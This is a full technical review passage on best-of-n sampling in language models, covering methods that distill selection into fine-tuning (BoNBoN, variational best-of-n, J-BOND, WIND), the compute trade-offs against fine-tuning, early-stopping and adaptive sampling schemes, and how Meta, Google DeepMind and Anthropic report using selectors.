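| Gemini's score against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gemini's score against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Gemini's score against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

Gemini rated the two methods almost equally on quality. J-BOND's gain on GSM8K is much larger, but neither method trained specifically for maths, so the gain may mean that J-BOND did less damage to an existing skill. The Gemma comparison includes neither best-of-n nor DPO, so it shows that J-BOND did somewhat better than one RL baseline, but not how much of best-of-n's gain it captured.

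### BoNBoN: learning from the worst sample too

Best-of-n discards every completion but one. Gui and colleagues, who also proved that best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate at a given KL divergence, use the lowest-scoring completion as well. The first part of their BoNBoN loss is the usual supervised loss on the best of n. The second part compares the best and the worst:

(log [π(best) / π(worst)] − log [π_base(best) / π_base(worst)] − m)².

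It trains the model to favor the best completion over the worst by a margin of m more than the base model does. The value of m follows from the best-of-n formula, which multiplies a completion's probability by n · F^(n−1). The average log quantile is −1/n for the best of n completions and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The difference between them, multiplied by n − 1, is

m = (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)).

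For n = 8, m is about 18.1, so the ratio between the two probabilities should grow by a factor of about 76 million. In the exact best-of-n distribution, the margin differs from pair to pair, but the loss uses the average, m, for every pair.

With the comparison loss alone, a model can widen the margin by making both completions less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. The supervised part prevents this by keeping the winner probable. They gave it a weight of 0.005, which made the two parts contribute about equally to the total loss.

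The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8B for single-turn dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts, with the best and worst of eight completions per prompt as training data. The baselines were DPO and IPO, a related method that uses the same kind of squared loss as BoNBoN. BoNBoN won about 85% of dialogue comparisons with the base model. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but only by changing the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of its answers. The estimated KL divergence largely did not reflect these changes in length.

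Part of BoNBoN's advantage came from its training data. DPO and IPO also did better when Gui and colleagues trained them on the best and worst of eight responses instead of the completions in the original datasets. With the same data, BoNBoN still had the best balance between win rate and side effects. Gui and colleagues did not compare BoNBoN with RL fine-tuning.

### Variational best-of-n: imitation by reinforcement learning

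Amini and colleagues use only the backward divergence. Their method, variational best-of-n, trains the model with PPO to maximize −KL(π ‖ π_BoN). Their simpler lower bound on this objective, which rewards the log quantile, log F, worked about as well.

To estimate F, they draw completions from the base model for every training prompt before training starts. With 250 samples per prompt, the estimated distribution of scores was statistically indistinguishable from one based on 600, and even 32 gave competitive results. The choice of n affects only the weight on log F, so a developer can aim for best-of-100 without drawing 100 samples at each step. However, a large n makes the precision of F more important. With 200 samples, estimates of F come in steps of half a percentage point, and at n = 100 one step near the top of the ranking changes the weighted reward by about 0.5 nats.

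In the first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the selector. They ran each method at several settings and looked for runs on the Pareto front, meaning runs for which no other fine-tuning run achieved a better result with equal or lower KL divergence. The table shows how many runs on the front came from each method.

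| Method | Front for win rate and KL | Front for selector score and KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on the raw score | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

DPO did well on win rate and PPO did well on average score, which fits the theory that the best method depends on the metric. Variational best-of-n did well on both. Best-of-n was better than all four, although its win rate and KL divergence in this comparison came from the formulas rather than measurements. These shares are a rough guide, because they also depend on how many settings each method was tried at and don't show how large the differences are.

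In a second, harder experiment, Amini and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts about relationships. They trained with a selector of the same size and judged the results with a better one, which had 6.9 billion parameters. The target was best-of-100. They sampled from the trained models at four temperatures; a lower temperature makes a model choose its most probable tokens more often. Best-of-100 had the highest win rate at every temperature, and variational best-of-n came closest to it overall. All the methods did about as well on posts about other subjects.

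Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but the two were comparable at 0.75 and 1. This weakens the case for the new objective, because the theory describes the model's own distribution, which corresponds to a temperature of 1. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at the lower temperatures.

BoNBoN performed poorly in both experiments, unlike in Gui and colleagues' own. This may be because BoNBoN learns from a fixed set of the base model's completions, while PPO keeps drawing new ones from the model being trained and can correct mistakes that arise during training. Each team may also have tuned its own method more carefully.

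### How much of the gain one sample keeps

The clearest figure comes from BoNBoN, where a single sample from the trained model beat the base model in about 85% of comparisons. Best-of-8 wins 88.9% in theory, and the base model would score 50% against itself, so the trained model achieved about 90% of the gain. The theoretical win rate for best-of-n is n/(n+1), which equals 85% when n is about 5.7. By that measure, one sample from the trained model was as good as the best of between five and six from the base model.

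This is a measure of how well the model learned to please the selector. Gui and colleagues used one selector both to label the training data and to judge the results, and people might have seen a smaller gain. The other studies used somewhat more independent judges, but none of the main results came from human raters:

| Method | Largest model | Compared with | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperHF | LLaMA-7B | Best-of-16, PPO | Second selector from the same pool of comparisons; GPT-4 |
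| J-BOND | Gemma 7B | REINFORCE | Training selector; Gemini; benchmarks |
| BoNBoN | Pythia-2.8B | Best-of-8, DPO, IPO | Selector that labeled the training data |
| Variational best-of-n | Pythia-2.8B | Best-of-100, PPO, DPO, BoNBoN | Larger selector |

Swamy and colleagues' experiments with summaries offer some support from outside this group. Their method that used a selector also trained on the best and worst samples, and it beat direct training when GPT-4o judged the summaries.

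All these models are small by current standards, and the selector may improve a stronger model's answers less. The gap between one sample and best-of-n probably also depends on n. Matching best-of-8 with one sample mostly requires the model to avoid its worse answers, while matching best-of-1,000 requires it to write answers that it used to produce very rarely.

Rewards based on quantiles may also help with the slow RL training that Razin and colleagues attributed to scores that are bunched together. Quantiles depend only on rank, so they spread these scores out. BOND and variational best-of-n should therefore be less sensitive to this problem, but their experiments did not test for it.

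### Where repeated distillation ends

J-BOND's KL penalty is measured against an anchor that follows the model, so nothing in the method pulls the model back towards its starting point. Sessa and colleagues consider this an advantage because the developer doesn't have to set the penalty's strength in advance. But the developer still has to decide when to stop training.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) show in *Faster WIND* that, in the ideal case where each round reproduces best-of-n exactly, repeating the training indefinitely converges to a model that no other model can beat more than half the time, according to the selector. This model writes only the completions with the highest score, so if the selector scores a bad answer highest, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

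To prevent this, a developer can mix the starting model back in after each round. The new model's probabilities are then proportional to

(best-of-n of the current model)^a · (current model)^b · (starting model)^(1−a−b).

For suitable values of a and b, Yang and colleagues proved that this converges to a balance between quality and closeness to the starting model. At that point, the model's probabilities satisfy

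π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · F_π(y)^(1/β),

where F_π(y) is the chance that a completion from the final model itself scores no higher than y, and β sets the strength of the pull towards the starting model. Ordinary best-of-n has the same form, but it measures the quantile against the base model and has n − 1 as the exponent.

If scores vary continuously, we can solve this equation exactly. For β above 1, the process converges to best-of-m from the starting model, with m = β/(β − 1). A β of 2 gives best-of-2, 1.1 gives best-of-11, and about 1.016 gives best-of-64. When β is 1 or below, m grows without limit, so the mixing slows the drift but does not stop it. A small change in β near 1 can therefore determine whether selection stays moderate or keeps getting stronger without limit.

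Yang and colleagues also proposed WIND (win rate dominance), a method that reaches almost the same result with less computation. It replaces the log of the win rate in the objective with the win rate itself. Without a KL penalty, the limit of repeated best-of-n also solves this simpler problem, and with a weak penalty the two solutions are very close. WIND draws two completions per prompt, has the selector compare them, and adjusts the model's probabilities by ordinary regression. Their guarantee for the method includes an error term of 2δ/β that more training data cannot remove, where δ is the selector's largest error in predicting which completion wins.

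The WIND experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with three rounds of training on 20,000 prompts each. The baselines were SPPO, which trains a model on comparisons between its own samples, and the researchers' own variant of J-BOND. GPT-4 scored the answers on MT-Bench, a chat test, from 1 to 10.

| After three rounds | GSM8K | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU (general knowledge) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
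| SPPO | 74.91 | 80.86 | 65.60 | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.12 | 77.36 | 65.83 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.18 | 79.31 | 65.87 | 8.20 |

Between the first and third rounds, the MT-Bench score rose from 7.99 to 8.20 with WIND but fell slightly with both baselines, from 8.03 to 7.91 with SPPO and from 7.86 to 7.78 with the J-BOND variant. These differences are small, and three rounds are far too few to test what the methods converge to. Yang and colleagues tested convergence on artificial problems with 100 possible answers each, and the results matched their predictions.

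### Training a model that will still use best-of-n

Distillation is designed for a model that will answer with one sample. If the developer plans to keep using best-of-n, a different kind of training may be better. Best-of-n works best with a model that produces at least one excellent completion in each pool that the selector can recognize, even if its average completion is mediocre.

Ordinary fine-tuning can make best-of-n less effective. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a test. After RL fine-tuning, it has a 90% chance of solving 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its accuracy with one sample rises from 20% to 36%. But with 32 samples and a perfect selector, its accuracy falls from 99.9% to 40%, because it no longer tries the approaches that used to solve the other problems. A similar loss of variety may be one reason best-of-n added little to *WebGPT*'s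 RL model.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, train the model directly for best-of-n sampling. The model draws n completions, the selector picks one, and the reward depends on whether that one is correct. If it is, the update raises its probability and lowers the probability of completions that the selector would have scored even higher, since they could displace a correct answer. This trains the model to avoid text that misleads the selector.

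When the selector is perfect and answers are either right or wrong, the method has a simple form. One version trains only on correct winners and weights each one by

n · p^(n−1) · (1 − p) / (1 − p^n),

where p is the model's chance of failing on that problem with a single sample. With n = 32, a problem that the model solves half the time has a weight of less than one hundred-millionth, because 32 samples will almost certainly include a correct answer already. The weight is 0.13 for a problem that it solves 10% of the time and 0.85 for one that it solves 1% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on the hard problems, where another correct sample would make a difference.

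Chow and colleagues tested these methods mainly on Gemma 2B and saw similar trends on a 9-billion-parameter model. They measured pass@n, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct, which is also the accuracy of best-of-n with a perfect selector. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, ordinary RL lowered pass@16 from 61.6% to 59.8%, while the version that trains only on correct winners raised it to 67.1%. On the MATH benchmark, ordinary RL slightly lowered pass@32, while the best of the new methods raised it from 60.0% to 67.0%.

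The gains with a trained selector were smaller. Best-of-32 accuracy on MATH rose from 26.8% to 30.8% when training and testing used the same selector. Models trained with the true answers instead of the selector improved much less on this measure, even though their pools contained a correct answer more often. Adapting to the selector and its weaknesses apparently helped more than producing better pools.

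The untrained model's pools contained a correct answer 60% of the time, but the selector picked one in only 26.8% of all cases. After training, the selector still picked a correct answer from only about half of the pools that contained one. A perfect selector would have added about 33 percentage points to the original model's accuracy, while training the writer added four.

Although the training was meant for best-of-32, it also raised single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%. That increase is about five-sixths of what the original model gained from best-of-32 selection. The five-sixths figure is based on correct answers, whereas BoNBoN's 90% is based on the selector's approval. But the training also used the true answers as rewards, so some of the improvement came from information the selector did not have.

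## What selection and fine-tuning each cost

Best-of-n sampling adds n − 1 generations and n scorings to every answer. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute up front, but each answer then needs only one sample. Which method uses less compute overall depends mainly on how many answers the model will give before the developer replaces it. Both methods need a trained selector, so the compute spent training it doesn't affect the comparison.

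### The break-even point

Let g be the cost of generating one answer, s the cost of scoring it, and T the cost of the whole fine-tuning run. If one sample from the tuned model is as good as the best-of-n winner, fine-tuning has paid for itself after

T / ((n − 1) · g + n · s)

answers. As an example, take a model and a selector with 8 billion parameters each, answers of 500 tokens, and n = 16. A common rule of thumb is that a model uses 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and 6 for each token it trains on. The table ignores the tokens in the prompt.

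| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Generate one answer | 8 × 10^12 |
| Score one answer | 8 × 10^12 |
| Train on one answer | 2.4 × 10^13 |
| Selection, per answer given (15 extra generations, 16 scorings) | 2.48 × 10^14 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, per prompt (16 generations, 16 scorings, 1 training step) | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on 100,000 prompts | 2.8 × 10^19 |

Dividing the last figure by the cost of selection gives about 113,000 answers. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day would reach that number in about 11 days.

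The break-even point is close to the number of training prompts because processing one training prompt takes almost the same compute as giving one best-of-16 answer. It therefore hardly depends on the size of the model or the length of the answers. With a selector of 1 billion parameters, selection and training both take less compute, and the break-even point only moves to about 124,000. Extra rounds of training matter more, since three rounds on 100,000 new prompts each would triple it. Failed runs also add to the training compute, and most of the PPO runs in Mukobi and colleagues' search for good settings failed.

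RL fine-tuning adds a pass through the base model to compute the KL penalty, and it trains on every completion instead of one in 16. It uses about 4.8 × 10^13 operations per completion, so the same compute budget would cover about 580,000 completions. PPO usually also trains a second network to predict the score, which takes more compute.

Counting operations can overstate how long selection takes. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that generating a few answers at a time leaves part of a GPU's computing capacity idle, because the chip spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory. Extra samples that use this idle capacity increase the running time by a smaller proportion than they increase the number of operations.

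### If one sample keeps only part of the gain

A distilled model usually falls somewhat short of best-of-n, so crediting it with the full cost of best-of-16 would overstate its savings. The table instead uses the smaller n that would give the same win rate as one sample from the tuned model, and counts only the cost of that smaller n. It takes the win rate of best-of-n to be n/(n+1).

| Share of best-of-16's gain that one sample keeps | Equivalent n | Selection cost avoided per answer | Break-even, answers |
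|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 2.5 × 10^14 | 113,000 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 213,000 |
| 75% | 4.9 | 7.1 × 10^13 | 397,000 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 842,000 |

BoNBoN kept about 90% of best-of-8's gain, as scored by the selector used in training. If fine-tuning keeps only that much of the gain, the break-even point is nearly twice as high as in the ideal case, but a busy service would still reach it in weeks.

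A developer who needs the full quality of best-of-16 can also combine the methods. If the tuned model's answers are as good as best-of-8.7, then best-of-2 on top of it is equivalent to best-of-17. That takes one extra generation and two scorings per answer instead of 15 and 16, and the savings offset the training after 125,000 answers. This only works if the tuned model's samples still differ enough for selection to help. In *WebGPT*, best-of-n did little better with the RL model's answers than with the imitation model's, perhaps partly because RL had made the answers less varied.

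### More samples or a larger model

Extra computation per answer can also go toward a larger model. *WebGPT* compared the two in 2021 by changing n and the size of the model and selector together, and measuring quality with a separate selector. It found that some selection was an efficient use of computation, but too much was not. Three of the efficient combinations were best-of-4 with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 with 13 billion and best-of-64 with 175 billion. At each step, n grew fourfold and the model 13- to 17-fold, so most of the additional computation went into the larger model.

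A rough calculation suggests that by n = 64, doubling n again raises the score no more than doubling the model's parameters, which takes about as much compute. In *WebGPT*, doubling the parameters of the model that wrote the answers raised its score by roughly 0.09 points, although the trend was noisy. Best-of-64's win rate of 68% corresponds to a gain of about 0.75 points over six doublings of n. If scores follow a bell curve, the first doubling added about 0.18 points and the last about 0.09. These figures come from GPT-3-generation models, and the best balance between n and model size may be quite different today.

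*WebGPT* also found that RL fine-tuning helped somewhat when little computation was available for each answer. This fits the break-even calculation, since a tuned model needs no extra samples.

### Stopping weak candidates early

Best-of-n generates every candidate in full, including those that start badly. Sun and colleagues describe a prompt asking how to steal money from a bank account. One answer opens with a refusal, and another starts to explain how hackers work. The selector scored the refusal's opening at 2.92 and the other opening at −1.88. The finished answers scored 8.19 and −0.50, respectively.

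Their method, speculative rejection, uses such early scores to decide which candidates to finish:

1. Start far more candidates than the GPU could finish, possibly thousands.
2. Generate until the GPU is about to run out of memory, which fills up as the answers get longer.
3. Score the unfinished answers and drop a fixed share with the lowest scores, for example half.
4. Continue with the rest, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the remaining answers are complete.
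5. Return the one with the highest final score.

In one test with 1,000 answers to the same prompt, stopping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at token 256 would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. This is an ideal figure, since nobody knows the winner's early score in advance. The selector also learned to score complete answers, so it can score an unfinished answer too low if its opening is weak.

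One H100 GPU could finish 120 answers at once. With Llama-3-8B as the writer, speculative rejection on that GPU reached a selector score for which ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs. Part of the advantage may come from the software, because Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient system for their own method and ran best-of-n with a standard library function. They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers with those of best-of-120:

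| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3% | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

The gain was smallest for the instruction-tuned model. Its answers are shorter, so there are fewer chances to drop weak ones. Most deployed assistants are instruction-tuned, so this model's column is the most relevant to them.

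The method is designed for very large n, where overoptimization is also most likely. Best-of-16 would not fill the memory of such a GPU, so a developer using it would have to drop candidates at a fixed point instead. *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (2024) does this after 128 or 256 tokens. With 500-token answers, dropping half of 16 candidates after 128 tokens saves 37% of the generated tokens.

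That paper also ranks candidates without a separate selector, by training the model to predict how likely an answer is to be at least as good as another attempt. In best-of-16 on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 84.2% for a single sample to 91.0%, compared with 87.7% for an ordinary selector. On the chat test AlpacaEval, the two methods scored almost the same, at 33.8% and 33.2%.

### Giving difficult prompts more samples

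With a fixed n, the model generates as many samples for a simple factual question as for a difficult one. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) illustrates the waste with two prompts and a total of 50 samples. The model answers the first prompt well 95% of the time and the second 5%. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts with a good answer is 1.72. If the developer instead starts with ten samples each and gives the other 30 to whichever prompt still lacks a good answer, the expected number is 1.87.

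AdaBoN applies this idea to ordinary selector scores. It uses 75% of the budget to sample evenly across a group of prompts, then estimates each prompt's score distribution from the results. It allocates the remaining samples one at a time to the prompt where another sample should raise the best score most.

Raman and colleagues tested 12 combinations of language model and selector on groups of five prompts, with an average of 120 samples per prompt. In the median group, AdaBoN beat an even split of the same budget 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the combination. It was also competitive with even splits of budgets 20% larger. Its advantage generally grew with the number of prompts in the group.

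AdaBoN needs several prompts at once, so it suits a developer generating training data better than one answering a single user. With only one prompt, it cannot allocate the remaining samples to other prompts, so it would use the full budget in two batches and take about twice as long as best-of-n for the same quality.

### Stopping when another sample isn't worth its cost

For a single prompt, the developer can save samples by stopping once an answer is good enough. Suppose the value of an answer is its quantile in the base model's ranking. If the best answer so far is at quantile u, one more sample raises the best quantile by (1 − u)²/2 on average. If another sample is worth drawing only when this average gain is at least 0.001, the developer should continue until u reaches about 0.955, which takes 22 samples on average. With the same threshold, the best fixed number of samples is n = 31,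 which uses more samples and gives a slightly worse answer on average.

This rule is the same as rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing answers until one reaches a fixed score. If the distribution of scores is known, the rule can match best-of-40 with an average of 20.5 samples, which is 48.75% fewer. In practice, the distribution differs from prompt to prompt, so the method has to estimate it while sampling.

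Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, developed a way to do this. They fit a simple curve to the upper half of the scores seen so far and use it to estimate the 99th-percentile score for the prompt. They then convert each score r into an acceptance rate,

min(1, 2 · sigmoid(r − r₉₉)),

which is 1 for an answer at the 99th percentile and 0.54 for an answer one point below it. This puts all prompts on a common scale. Sampling stops when the likely improvement in acceptance rate is worth less than the cost of a sample. Because early estimates are uncertain, the method uses an optimistic estimate of that improvement, so it tends to sample too much rather than too little.

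Tests of the method used four language models, two selectors and 200 prompts. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, it needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than best-of-n with a fixed n, and the reduction was largest at the highest targets. With equal budgets, its answers beat those of fixed best-of-n more than 54% of the time in most of the cost settings tested. These comparisons use the selectors' scores, so they measure how efficiently the method finds answers that score well with the selector.

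### The price of sampling in sequence

Sampling one answer at a time saves computation but takes longer. Twenty answers in sequence take about 20 times as long as one, while 40 in parallel may take only a little longer than one. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, therefore allow at most two batches. If the best answer in the first batch is at quantile u, a second batch of m samples should raise the best quantile by

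m/(m+1) − u + u^(m+1)/(m+1).

For a second batch of 16, the expected gain is 0.051 when u is 0.9, but only 0.003 when u is 0.98. If each sample costs 0.001, the batch costs 0.016, so it is worth drawing only in the first case. The rule also subtracts a penalty for the expected delay, which it estimates from the time the first batch took, so it is less likely to draw a second batch when the server is busy.

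When delay had no cost, the method matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer samples. It would have used 25.0% fewer if it had known the true quantiles, so estimation error removes much of the possible saving. The next table shows the savings when delay has a cost, as a share of the total cost of best-of-40.

| How a batch's delay grows with its size | One second costs as much as 10 samples | One second costs as much as 100 samples |
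|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Partly | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| In proportion | 14.0% | 28.2% |

If the server can generate all the samples in parallel, adapting n saves almost nothing once users' waiting time is counted. It saves a lot only when the server must generate them one at a time. The figures come from simulations in which delays varied widely and the first batch's delay perfectly predicted the second's, which favours the method. Jacobson and colleagues have not yet tested it on a live server.

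### Stopping at a good enough answer

Ordinary selectors can rank answers but can't show whether any is acceptable, because the comparisons they are trained on determine only the differences between scores. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) adds a third option to each comparison, rejecting both answers, and fixes that option's score at zero. A positive score therefore means that people would rather have the answer than nothing. The system can then sample in small batches and stop once an answer scores high enough.

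With a threshold of zero and a budget of 32 samples in two batches, the average time per answer fell almost 23%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. The selector accepted about as many bad answers as with ordinary best-of-32.

A stricter version reduces such mistakes by raising the threshold as the number of samples grows, because a bad answer is more likely to get a high score by luck in a larger pool. The threshold was 0.26 for 4 samples and 0.75 for 32. This cut the number of bad answers that the system approved from 210 to 63, while the average quality of the chosen answers fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But the system also approved only 65.7% of the good answers, down from 95.4%. That may be acceptable if it can pass questions to a human agent, but not if it has to answer everything itself.

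In Rho and Lee's small experiment, a model with 270 million parameters wrote film reviews, and a sentiment classifier judged them in place of humans.

### Choosing n

Sun and colleagues give 4 to 128 as the practical range for n. If the selector were always right, a developer could choose n based only on the price of each sample, as in the example that gave n = 31. With a real selector, too large an n can lower quality while the scores keep rising, so the developer also needs independent evidence of quality to choose n.

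The most direct approach is to draw one large pool of answers per prompt, have people judge them, and use the estimator from *WebGPT* to calculate the quality for every n. This takes many judgments per prompt. The method that Schweisthal and colleagues published in October 2026 needs only one, such as a user's rating of the single answer they saw. It combines that rating with a pool of unrated answers to the same prompt and a model that predicts ratings. The estimate for each prompt is

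predicted rating of the best-of-n winner + w · (actual rating − predicted rating of the rated answer),

averaged over all prompts. The weight w is how many times more likely best-of-n is than the base model to return the rated answer. For long answers, this is the familiar n · F^(n−1), and the pool supplies the quantile F. An answer at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8 at n = 8, so if the model predicted a rating of 0.6 and the user gave 1, the correction for that prompt is about 1.5. Over many prompts, these corrections cancel the prediction model's errors, even if it is systematically wrong. The method needs no access to the language model's weights or probabilities.

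In a simulation with a flawed prediction model, estimates of quality based on the predictions alone were off by 0.049 at n = 8 and by 0.369 at n = 256. With the correction, the error was at most 0.003, but the estimate is much less precise for large n. The 95% interval was 0.05 wide at n = 8 and 0.46 wide at n = 256, because at n = 256 only about the top 2% of rated answers have a weight above 1.

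Schweisthal and colleagues offer two rules for choosing n from the estimates. The first picks the n with the highest estimated quality. The second, Safe Improvement, calculates a cautious lower limit on how much each n improves on a single sample, then picks the n with the highest limit, or n = 1 if no limit is above zero. They tested both rules on GSM8K with a strong small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and the weak OASST selector. A fixed n of 256 often gave worse results than no selection. Both rules did substantially better, and Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than the first rule.

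### Delay and memory

Even when all n samples run in parallel, best-of-n is slower than a single sample. Jacobson and colleagues list three reasons: some samples may have to wait for a place on the server, the batch finishes only when its longest answer does, and a larger batch can slow down every token. The user also sees nothing until the selector chooses an answer. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to generate, while a tuned model could show its words from the start.

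Scoring adds little delay if the selector reads each answer once and outputs a number. Some newer selectors write out their reasoning first. *C2* (2026) reported that such selectors took an average of 1.6 to 2.0 seconds per example on one A100 GPU, while a version that also writes its own criteria took 3.6 to 4.8 seconds. For selectors that judge every step of a solution, the computation needed for scoring grows with the number of steps multiplied by the number of candidates at each step, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

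The selector also takes up memory for as long as the service runs. At two bytes per parameter, the model and selector in the break-even example need 16 gigabytes each, plus working memory for 16 answers. A tuned model needs no selector after training. RL fine-tuning keeps the model in training, the base model and the selector in memory together, but only during training.

### Changing preferences and closed models

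Best-of-n is easier to change. If a company revises its policy on what a good answer is, it has to train a new selector under either method, but with fine-tuning it must also train the language model again. In the example, a company that retrains every month would need to generate about 113,000 answers a month for fine-tuning to cost less than best-of-n. The same applies to a company that serves many customers with different preferences, since each tuned model has to produce enough answers to recover its own training cost.

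If a model is available only through an API and its owner doesn't offer fine-tuning, best-of-n is the only one of the two methods a customer can use. The customer pays the owner's price for every extra sample, no matter how many answers the service gives. The customer also can't save money with speculative rejection, which requires control over the GPU that generates the answers. The stopping rules of Kalayci and colleagues and of Jacobson and colleagues need only finished answers and their scores, plus, for Jacobson and colleagues' rule, the time the answers took.

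## What developers report from released models

Developers mostly report using selectors in training, and a company whose model answers millions of questions a day would soon recover the cost of fine-tuning. Developers' papers and posts cover larger models and far more human comparisons than most academic experiments. But they are weak evidence about what caused an improvement, because developers change many things together before a release, rarely test each one separately, and have commercial reasons to withhold details.

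### Llama 2: selection in rounds

*Llama 2* (2023) gives an unusually full account of how Meta trained a family of chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Meta first fine-tuned the models on 27,540 human-written examples. The researchers compared 180 of these with the model's own answers and found that the model's were often about as good, so they put more of the annotators' effort into comparing answers. The annotators made about 1.4 million comparisons. For each, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, and recorded which was better and by how much.

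Meta trained separate selectors for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. It initialized both from checkpoints of the chat model, because a selector with less information than the chat model might fail to detect invented facts and score them highly.

On Meta's own test data, the helpfulness selector agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time. It agreed 80.7% of the time when they rated one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. So a selector with low overall accuracy can still be fairly reliable when the choice matters most.

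Meta received new comparisons every week and used them to train better selors and five successive versions of the model, RLHF-V1 to V5. Up to V4, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with samples from the newest 70-billion-parameter model. After that, it also ran PPO on the resulting model before sampling again. The PPO stage lasted 200 to 400 steps. Each step took about 330 seconds for the largest model, for a total of 18 to 37 hours.

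Like Anthropic, Meta kept collecting comparisons of its latest models' answers so that its selectors would stay accurate. To check for overoptimization, Meta scored the answers with a more general selector trained on public data. The two selectors' scores did not diverge, and the researchers suspected that the regular updates had helped.

Repeated selection caused one visible loss. V3, which learned only from V2's samples, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all previous rounds to the training data and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures.

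Fine-tuning also changed the best sampling temperature. For Meta's RL-tuned model, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples, and Meta advised readjusting it as training progressed. A higher temperature can restore some of the variety that selection depends on.

Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples for selection. Meta trained the smaller models on the selected answers, which were better than those models could have written themselves. Meta left analysis of this step for later work, so we don't know how much better it was than training each small model on its own samples.

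Llama 2's final lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. The lead was larger with Meta's selectors as judges than with GPT-4, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time with GPT-4. Human raters compared the largest model with ChatGPT on a different set of prompts, which included no coding or reasoning. They preferred Llama 2 in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, a win rate of about 52% if each tie counts as half a win.

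### Llama 3 and Gemma 3

For Llama 3, Meta kept the selection step but replaced PPO with DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round but sometimes from the model that was best at a particular skill. The selector picked one answer for supervised fine-tuning, which was followed by DPO. Meta had also tried PPO but found that DPO took less compute for large models and gave better results.

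Meta therefore trained Llama 3 on human comparisons both indirectly, through a selector that chose supervised examples, and directly, through DPO. Meta also more than doubled the rate at which it could generate answers by using PagedAttention, which manages memory so that all the answers to a prompt share the stored computation for that prompt.

Google DeepMind used best-of-n distillation in Gemma 3, a family of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two stages of post-training. The models first learned to imitate a large instruction-tuned teacher, then went through RL with improved versions of three methods:

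- **BOND** trains a model to write like its own best-of-n winners.
- **WARM** averages the weights of several selectors to make one, which can give some of the benefit of an ensemble without the cost of running every member.
- **WARP** averages the weights of fine-tuned language models.

The averaged selector learned from human feedback, but it was only one source of reward. The team also rewarded code that ran correctly and maths answers that matched known solutions.

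In Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models, the largest Gemma 3 model had a preliminary Elo score of 1338, compared with 1220 for the largest Gemma 2 model. The 118-point gap means people would prefer the newer model about 66% of the time. But Google DeepMind had also changed the architecture, the pretraining data and the rest of the post-training. Its ablations, experiments that change or remove one part at a time, covered attention layers and the size of the teacher used in pretraining, among other things, but not BOND. Gemma 3 therefore shows that a major developer found BOND practical, but how much the method contributed is unknown.

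### Claude: many attempts at one question

Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports large gains from selection without further training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, can reason at length before it answers. Researchers had it reason through the same question many times in parallel, then selected an answer without knowing which was correct. They tried a learned scoring model and a majority vote, which returns the most common answer.

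Selecting answers with the scoring model gave 84.8% accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. This used as much computation as 256 independent samples, with a limit of 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy kept rising after majority voting stopped helping. A good scoring model can pick out a correct answer that the model reaches only occasionally, which majority voting can't do however many samples it has.

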